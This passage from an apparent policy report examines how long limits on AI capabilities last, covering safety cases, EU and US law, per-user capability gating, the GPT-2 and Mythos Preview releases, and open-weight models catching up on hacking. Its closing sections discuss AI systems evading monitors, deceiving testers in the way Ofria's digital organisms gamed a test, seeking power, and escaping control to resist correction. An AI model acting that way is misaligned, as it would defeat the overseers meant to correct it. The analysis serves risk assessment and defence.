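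If METR is right, the judgement holds only while the models stay about as weak as they were. AISI's cybersecurity tests show how it could fail without any new training. A larger token budget alone lengthened the tasks that the best models could reliably complete from about 2 hours to 14, so an argument that a model couldn't carry out a ten-hour attack would have held only at the smaller budget. New weights can also undermine the argument. The report covered models as of July 15, so the assessment was three months old when METR published its review on October 20.

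Anthropic's policy allows the first safety case for misalignment to rely heavily on capability limits, but Anthropic says later ones will probably need monitoring, restrictions on what models can access, and evidence that the models don't tend to deceive people. Arguments based on these can fail too, since a more capable model may be better at evading monitors. But a developer can strengthen monitoring as its models improve and arguments based on capability limits get weaker.

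One precaution is to state in a risk judgement the conditions under which it would stop applying. In 2025 Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic extended this argument to future models only within a specified scope. OpenAI likewise says it records foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk may no longer hold. For the research assistant, such a condition might be that someone connects it to a laboratory robot.

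### What the law requires when a model changes

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, this generally happens when the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. The company's duties then cover only its changes.

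Hardly any of the changes researchers have used to restore or add capabilities come close to that threshold. Even O'Brien and colleagues' long attack on their filtered models used only about 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining, and a new scaffold uses no training compute. The threshold saves small businesses a lot of paperwork, but compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes what a model can do.

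Most of the responsibility for later gains therefore stays with the original provider. If its model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider can show compliance by signing the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI's six-month checks and its reports on materially changed models are part of how it follows the Code. This can work for a hosted model, but the original developer of an open-weight model may never hear of a modification and can't undo it.

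California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to publish a report when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, and a vague framework is harder to violate. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its framework, though it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

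New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and takes largely the same approach. Neither law requires a university laboratory to report anything when it adds a browser to the research assistant, because the laboratory didn't train a frontier model.

These laws also depend on documents that companies can rewrite. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. In the 2026 version, Anthropic says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations alone, because if one careful developer paused, less careful ones might set the pace. Stelling and colleagues had already found that some companies' commitments had weakened over time without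 clear justification.

### Limits that vary by user

A developer that hosts its model can set different limits for different people and tighten them if a later test finds new abilities. It usually applies these limits without changing the model's weights. Anthropic, for example, exempts some trusted users from its filters. The model still has the withheld ability, so anyone who gets past the filters can use it.

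Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, tried putting such limits inside a single set of weights. They divided parts of a small open-weight model, Qwen3-1.7B, into components that the provider can switch off before the model answers a particular user. The model has 84 places where components can be switched off, with ten settings at each. They searched for combinations that lowered the model's scores on hazardous biology, chemistry or cybersecurity while preserving its scores on related subjects.

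Someone barred from both biology and chemistry gets the more restrictive of the two settings at every place. If *c* is one set of restrictions and *c′* another, the combined setting at place κ is

$$c_{\text{both}}(\kappa) = \min\{c(\kappa),\ c'(\kappa)\}$$

On questions that the search hadn't used, the restrictions combined fairly reliably. Adding a second restriction lowered the score on the first forbidden subject by a further 2 to 3 percentage points on average. It sometimes raised the score slightly, but never by a statistically significant amount.

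The model's usefulness was less predictable. Suppose the model scores the right answer to a harmless question 1 point above the next-best answer, and each restriction reduces that lead by 0.6. Under either restriction alone, the right answer still leads by 0.4 points. Under both, it trails by 0.2, so the model answers wrongly. When Vanagas and colleagues combined the biology and chemistry settings, the model got 3 of the 92 harmless questions wrong that it had answered correctly under each setting separately, and it became worse at predicting ordinary text. They also proved that this damage has no general limit. In principle, two restrictions that lose no correct answers separately could together lose every answer the developer wanted to keep.

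A developer therefore can't approve each restriction separately and assume that any mixture will work. With ten optional restrictions, there are 1,023 possible combinations to test. On new questions, the individual restrictions also had at most half the effect that the search had suggested, and the cybersecurity one had none. The method offers no protection once someone has the weights, because the restrictions don't withstand further training.

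Any limit that varies by user also requires the developer to know who the user is. A government directive required a licence only for giving foreigners access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including foreigners living in the United States. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so in June 2026 it had to suspend both models for every customer in the world.

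## How much time does a limit gain if it will not last?

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dates the end of that suspension to July 1, 19 days after it began. Most capability limits last longer, but developers can still expect somebody to get around them eventually. A temporary limit is worth having if people use the time well and don't give up too much while they wait.

### A simple model

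Suppose people can get around a limit in *k* ways, and the *i*-th way takes *t*<sub>i</sub> months. They have the missing ability as soon as the fastest way works, so the time gained is

$$T = \min(t_1, t_2, \dots, t_k)$$

and the value of the limit is

$$V = D(T) - F(T)$$

Here *D* is the value of what people do to prepare in that time, such as fixing vulnerable software, and *F* is the value of what users could have done with the unlimited system. If nobody prepares, the delay mostly postpones the same harm.

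Suppose the company publishes the research assistant's weights, with the virology still missing. Someone could build a scaffold that searches for the missing papers, someone could fine-tune the model on them, or another company could publish an equally good model without the limit. The table gives invented times, in months, for each route.

| What the company does | Search scaffold | Fine-tuning | Rival model | Time gained |
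|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 2 | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Makes fine-tuning take twice as long | 2 | 12 | 9 | 2 |
| Blocks the search route | Never | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Does both | Never | 12 | 9 | 9 |

Doubling the time fine-tuning takes gains nothing as long as the search route still takes two months. A developer could therefore use a very tamper-resistant data filter and gain no extra time. In the last row, the company has done all it can with its own product, and how long the limit lasts depends on the rival. DeepSeek's release tiers take this third route into account by loosening as competitors publish stronger models.

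The rule is less strict when the times are uncertain. If the search route is equally likely to take 2 months or 10, slowing fine-tuning raises the average time gained from 4 months to 5.5, because fine-tuning is sometimes the fastest route. The available routes also depend on who is trying. A student who can write a scaffold may not be able to fine-tune a large model, while a government can do either and may already employ virologists. A developer should estimate *T* separately for each group it worries about.

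More time isn't always better. If there are 60 serious flaws and engineers can fix 10 a month, they need six months. Extending the limit to a seventh month would make users go without the capability for longer, when there are no serious flaws left to fix.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, on February 14, 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it first published only a version with 124 million weights. It released versions with 355 million weights in May and 774 million in August, then the full model on November 5.

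OpenAI held back the full model for almost nine months, but the limit gained just over six months because two Brown University students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replica of the same size on August 22. They had trained it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's research partners studied how convincing readers found the model's text and how extremists might fine-tune it. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but didn't consider it accurate enough to use alone. In November, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. That doesn't show that the delay prevented misuse, because GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous.

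### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

The danger was much clearer with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. The model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws in important software. Anthropic attributes the model's hacking skill to its general skill with code, so leaving out the hacking skill would have made it worse at coding. Instead, the company limited access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain widely used software, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model.

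Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. If everyone else had stayed on the trend, defenders would have had about seven months before other models caught up.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 22 the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and its figures for these show that finding flaws was much faster than the rest of the process.

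| Serious flaws in open-source software, by May 22 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, including some unchecked | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

At these rates, Anthropic expected nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 to be both real and serious. After six weeks, maintainers had patched about 2% of that number. Anthropic thought this count of patches was probably too low and expected many more to follow, since maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked it to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

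Businesses fixing their own code moved faster, using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Much of the useful preparation therefore didn't require the restricted model. Open-source projects might have benefited more from extra staff to check and install fixes than from wider access to that model.

Anthropic widened access in stages. On June 2, it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it released two versions of a successor: Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners, and Fable 5 for the public, which is the same model with filters that block most hacking work. In August, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to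 more defenders*, 2026). They received a list of flaws and suggested fixes but couldn't send the model their own instructions.

### When others caught up

OpenAI caught up quickly. It released GPT-5.5 in the same month as Mythos Preview, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares the two on simulated attacks. On an attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Only Mythos Preview completed the second, harder attack. By June 23, OpenAI had a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, that beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

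These were closed models, so OpenAI could still filter requests and ban users. An open-weight model took longer to appear. On August 14 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which had practised finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments during training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access first. Anyone could download the model by the end of the month, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

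In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. Like Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without human help, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

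Another estimate puts GLM-5.3 lower. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks and finds that GLM-5.3 matched the level closed frontier models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so that level dates to January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. By this estimate, Anthropic still had a small lead over open-weight models when GLM-5.3 appeared. But a model weaker than Mythos Preview overall can still be good enough for many of the same attacks.

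Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox security fixes before the updated browser reaches users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 these fixes and had it work out which flaws they repaired and how to attack browsers that didn't have them yet. It compromised all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. A user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours, although the researchers spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work.

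The model failed against Google's Chrome after similar spending. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla patched in October after the researchers reported it. The result is still awkward for Project Glasswing, because attackers can use a published fix to work out where to look. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but the attacks took less than two days. To get the full benefit of its head start, Mozilla had to change how it released fixes as well as find more flaws.

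### How far behind are open-weight models?

Estimates of the lag depend on the ability and the test. In the table, CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

| Source | What it measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Separate hacking tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated attacks on networks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Just under 7 months |
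| Barry | Hacking benchmarks | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability | Best available since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General capability | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested April 2026 | About 8 months |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in hacking ability seems to have narrowed. But the institute tested GLM-5.2 against models from before April. It warns that the result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. AISI is more confident in the figure for separate tasks than in the one for network attacks, which rests on fewer tests.

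A lag in months also says little about the size of the difference. Between late 2024 and February 2026, AISI found that the length of hacking task the best models could reliably complete doubled every 4.7 months. On that trend, a model 4 to 7 months behind can handle tasks between about a half and a third as long:

$$2^{4/4.7} \approx 1.8 \qquad 2^{7/4.7} \approx 2.8$$

For an attacker who can keep trying, the first success may matter more than the average. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model that appeared on July 16, with its weights due later that month. In the 20-hour network attack, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test of 41 browser flaws, it never ran its own code on a target, while the best models did so on about 20. Yet it completed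 the whole network attack once in ten attempts, only about three months after Mythos Preview appeared. The simulated network had no active defenders, so real companies would be harder to attack.

Price can also shorten a limit's useful life. AISI calculated that a full-length attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model is weaker, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus.

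### Is it better to delay or to prepare?

Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), argue that restricting access to a dangerous ability gets harder over time because the cost of reproducing it falls. They want society to prepare by making harmful uses less likely, defending against them and repairing the damage. For ransomware in a hospital, that could mean prosecuting the gangs, patching the software and keeping working backups. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), calls the time between the first system with a dangerous ability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Toner recommends using that time to strengthen defences, since trying to stop the spread permanently is likely to fail.

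Thinking Machines applies the same reasoning to its own releases. It proposes giving access first to defenders, then to the public through a monitored service, and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports it. A model that is too risky to publish today may become safer to publish once people have fixed the systems it could attack.

Attackers may adapt faster than defenders. Papadatos observes in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Project Glasswing partly addresses this by giving defenders a head start. But a few months is enough to patch a browser and much too short to replace a hospital's old equipment, so defenders have to start slow work like this before anyone builds the dangerous model.

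In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on that slow work. They argue for reforming institutions and call society's resilience the most neglected protection against AI risks. They expect AI to be transformative, but think people and organisations will largely determine how fast its effects arrive. On this view, money spent on better staffing for open-source projects is useful whichever model appears next, while a limit on one model loses its value when a rival catches up.

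The Glasswing figures support them to some extent, because there were too few people to fix the flaws. But building resilience takes time, and a limit can provide some of it. A company can patch its software in days, whereas a new vaccine takes far longer because it has to be tested and manufactured. The case for holding back an ability is therefore stronger for engineered viruses than for most hacking. Governments and companies can both limit abilities and build resilience, and the dispute is mainly about which should get additional funding.

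### Can a delay make things worse?

A limit can give people false assurance. A water company that believes dangerous models are locked away may put off replacing its old software. Anthropic tried to prevent this by announcing that its lead wouldn't last. In June it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. By its own later assessment, one such model was free to download in under three months. A published estimate is better than none, but defenders should plan for the early end of the range or sooner.

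A delay can also lead to a sudden jump in the capability available to the public. Developers keep improving the models they hold back while the public uses weaker ones. If somebody steals or publishes a held-back model, defenders face several months of progress in a day. Staged access reduces this danger because security teams have already seen what the model can do, and the public has had access to a filtered version.

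People disagree about how bad such a jump would have been in April. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights. Lambert expected more attacks, but thought they would accelerate existing trends rather than cause a new kind of catastrophe. Lambert also pointed out that little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release.

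A wave of critical vulnerabilities then followed, which some people called "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stands by the argument but is nervous about it, and concedes that "fine" understates how expensive and difficult the repairs were. Attackers need to take several more steps after finding a flaw, such as luring victims to a web page, which is a good reason to expect fewer disasters than the number of flaws suggests. But defenders had been using Mythos Preview for more than four months when GLM-5.3 arrived, so we can't infer from a quiet September what would have happened in April.

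The third objection is that restricting a model gives **power** to whoever keeps access, at everyone else's disadvantage. Z.ai made this argument when it launched GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen report that the company wanted advanced defensive tools to reach open-source developers and smaller security teams rather than stay with a few companies with closed models. Z.ai benefits commercially from this position, but small teams did have to wait. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, makes a similar case. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in.

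Open weights give attackers the same help, and nobody can take it back. Anthropic's scanning service is a partial answer, because a small company can get its flaws fixed by a model it can't use against anyone else. But Anthropic still chooses who may use the full model, and the US government had to approve the return of Mythos 5 to American organisations in June. Independent oversight of those decisions would address the objection more directly than publishing the weights, but it would have to be in place before the next restricted model.

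### Misuse and power-seeking

So far, the delay has been useful because it gives people time to build defences against other people who use AI to attack them. A patched browser flaw stays fixed when a stronger model appears, and a hospital with good backups can recover from an attack whichever model the attacker used.

Some of these defences also make it harder for an AI system to seek power. Carlsmith compares such a system to a contractor called Bob. Bob doesn't need to share his employer's goals if the employer pays him and keeps him out of the company bank account. Better software security can similarly keep an AI system away from money or computing power it might want. But the protection fails if Bob becomes better at hacking than the people who secured the account.

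For power-seeking, then, fixing today's flaws is only part of what the time is needed for. Carlsmith asks whether success with limited systems can lead to a different method that works on stronger ones. For example, a laboratory could get a fairly capable but specialised system to behave safely, then use it for alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The system might design experiments on detecting deception in a more capable model. Carlsmith thinks this kind of automation will probably be necessary anyway, because AI will be doing more and more of the research that makes systems stronger.

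He doubts that it will be enough, because the limited systems may not have a good plan, and asking ever more capable ones could take developers past the point where they can keep control. Developers would then have gained time from the limit without finding a method.

People may be able to avoid part of this problem by giving a limited system smaller tasks that don't require a complete plan, such as finding a bug in a monitoring tool or repeating an experiment. They still have to judge the results. Engineers can run a patched program to see whether the attack still works, but they have no comparable test of whether a new training method will keep a much stronger system honest.

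Success with the weaker system may be misleading. If a method works because the system is too weak to deceive its testers, it will fail once the limit no longer holds. Carlsmith cites a simulated-evolution experiment in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. Ofria's program paused each new mutant, measured its rate of reproduction in a separate test environment, and deleted the fast ones. The organisms evolved to stop reproducing during the test and resume afterwards. They did this without understanding the test, which an advanced AI system might understand very well.

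Help from AI also has to speed up alignment research more than it speeds up everything else. Suppose people need *A* years to find an adequate method and have *C* years before somebody builds a system that requires it. If AI makes the first kind of work *a* times faster and the second *c* times faster, the method arrives in time only if

$$\frac{A}{a} < \frac{C}{c}$$

If *A* is six years and *C* is four, doubling the speed of both shortens them to three years and two, and the method is still late. To be in time, alignment research would have to speed up by more than 1.5 times as much as the rest of AI research. A limit can help by keeping *C* large, if competitors observe it too, or by reserving the most capable research systems for safety work. The second option requires a developer not to use those systems to help build its next product.

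Carlsmith adds that a mistake here is harder to recover from than most engineering failures. Aircraft became safe partly because investigators learned from crashes, each of which did limited damage. A system that gains power after escaping control could copy itself and resist correction, more like an engineered virus. Defenders who misjudge how long a limit on hacking will last can still patch their software late, though they may suffer some harm first, but a developer that removes a limit before it has a way to control the stronger system may not be able to correct its mistake.
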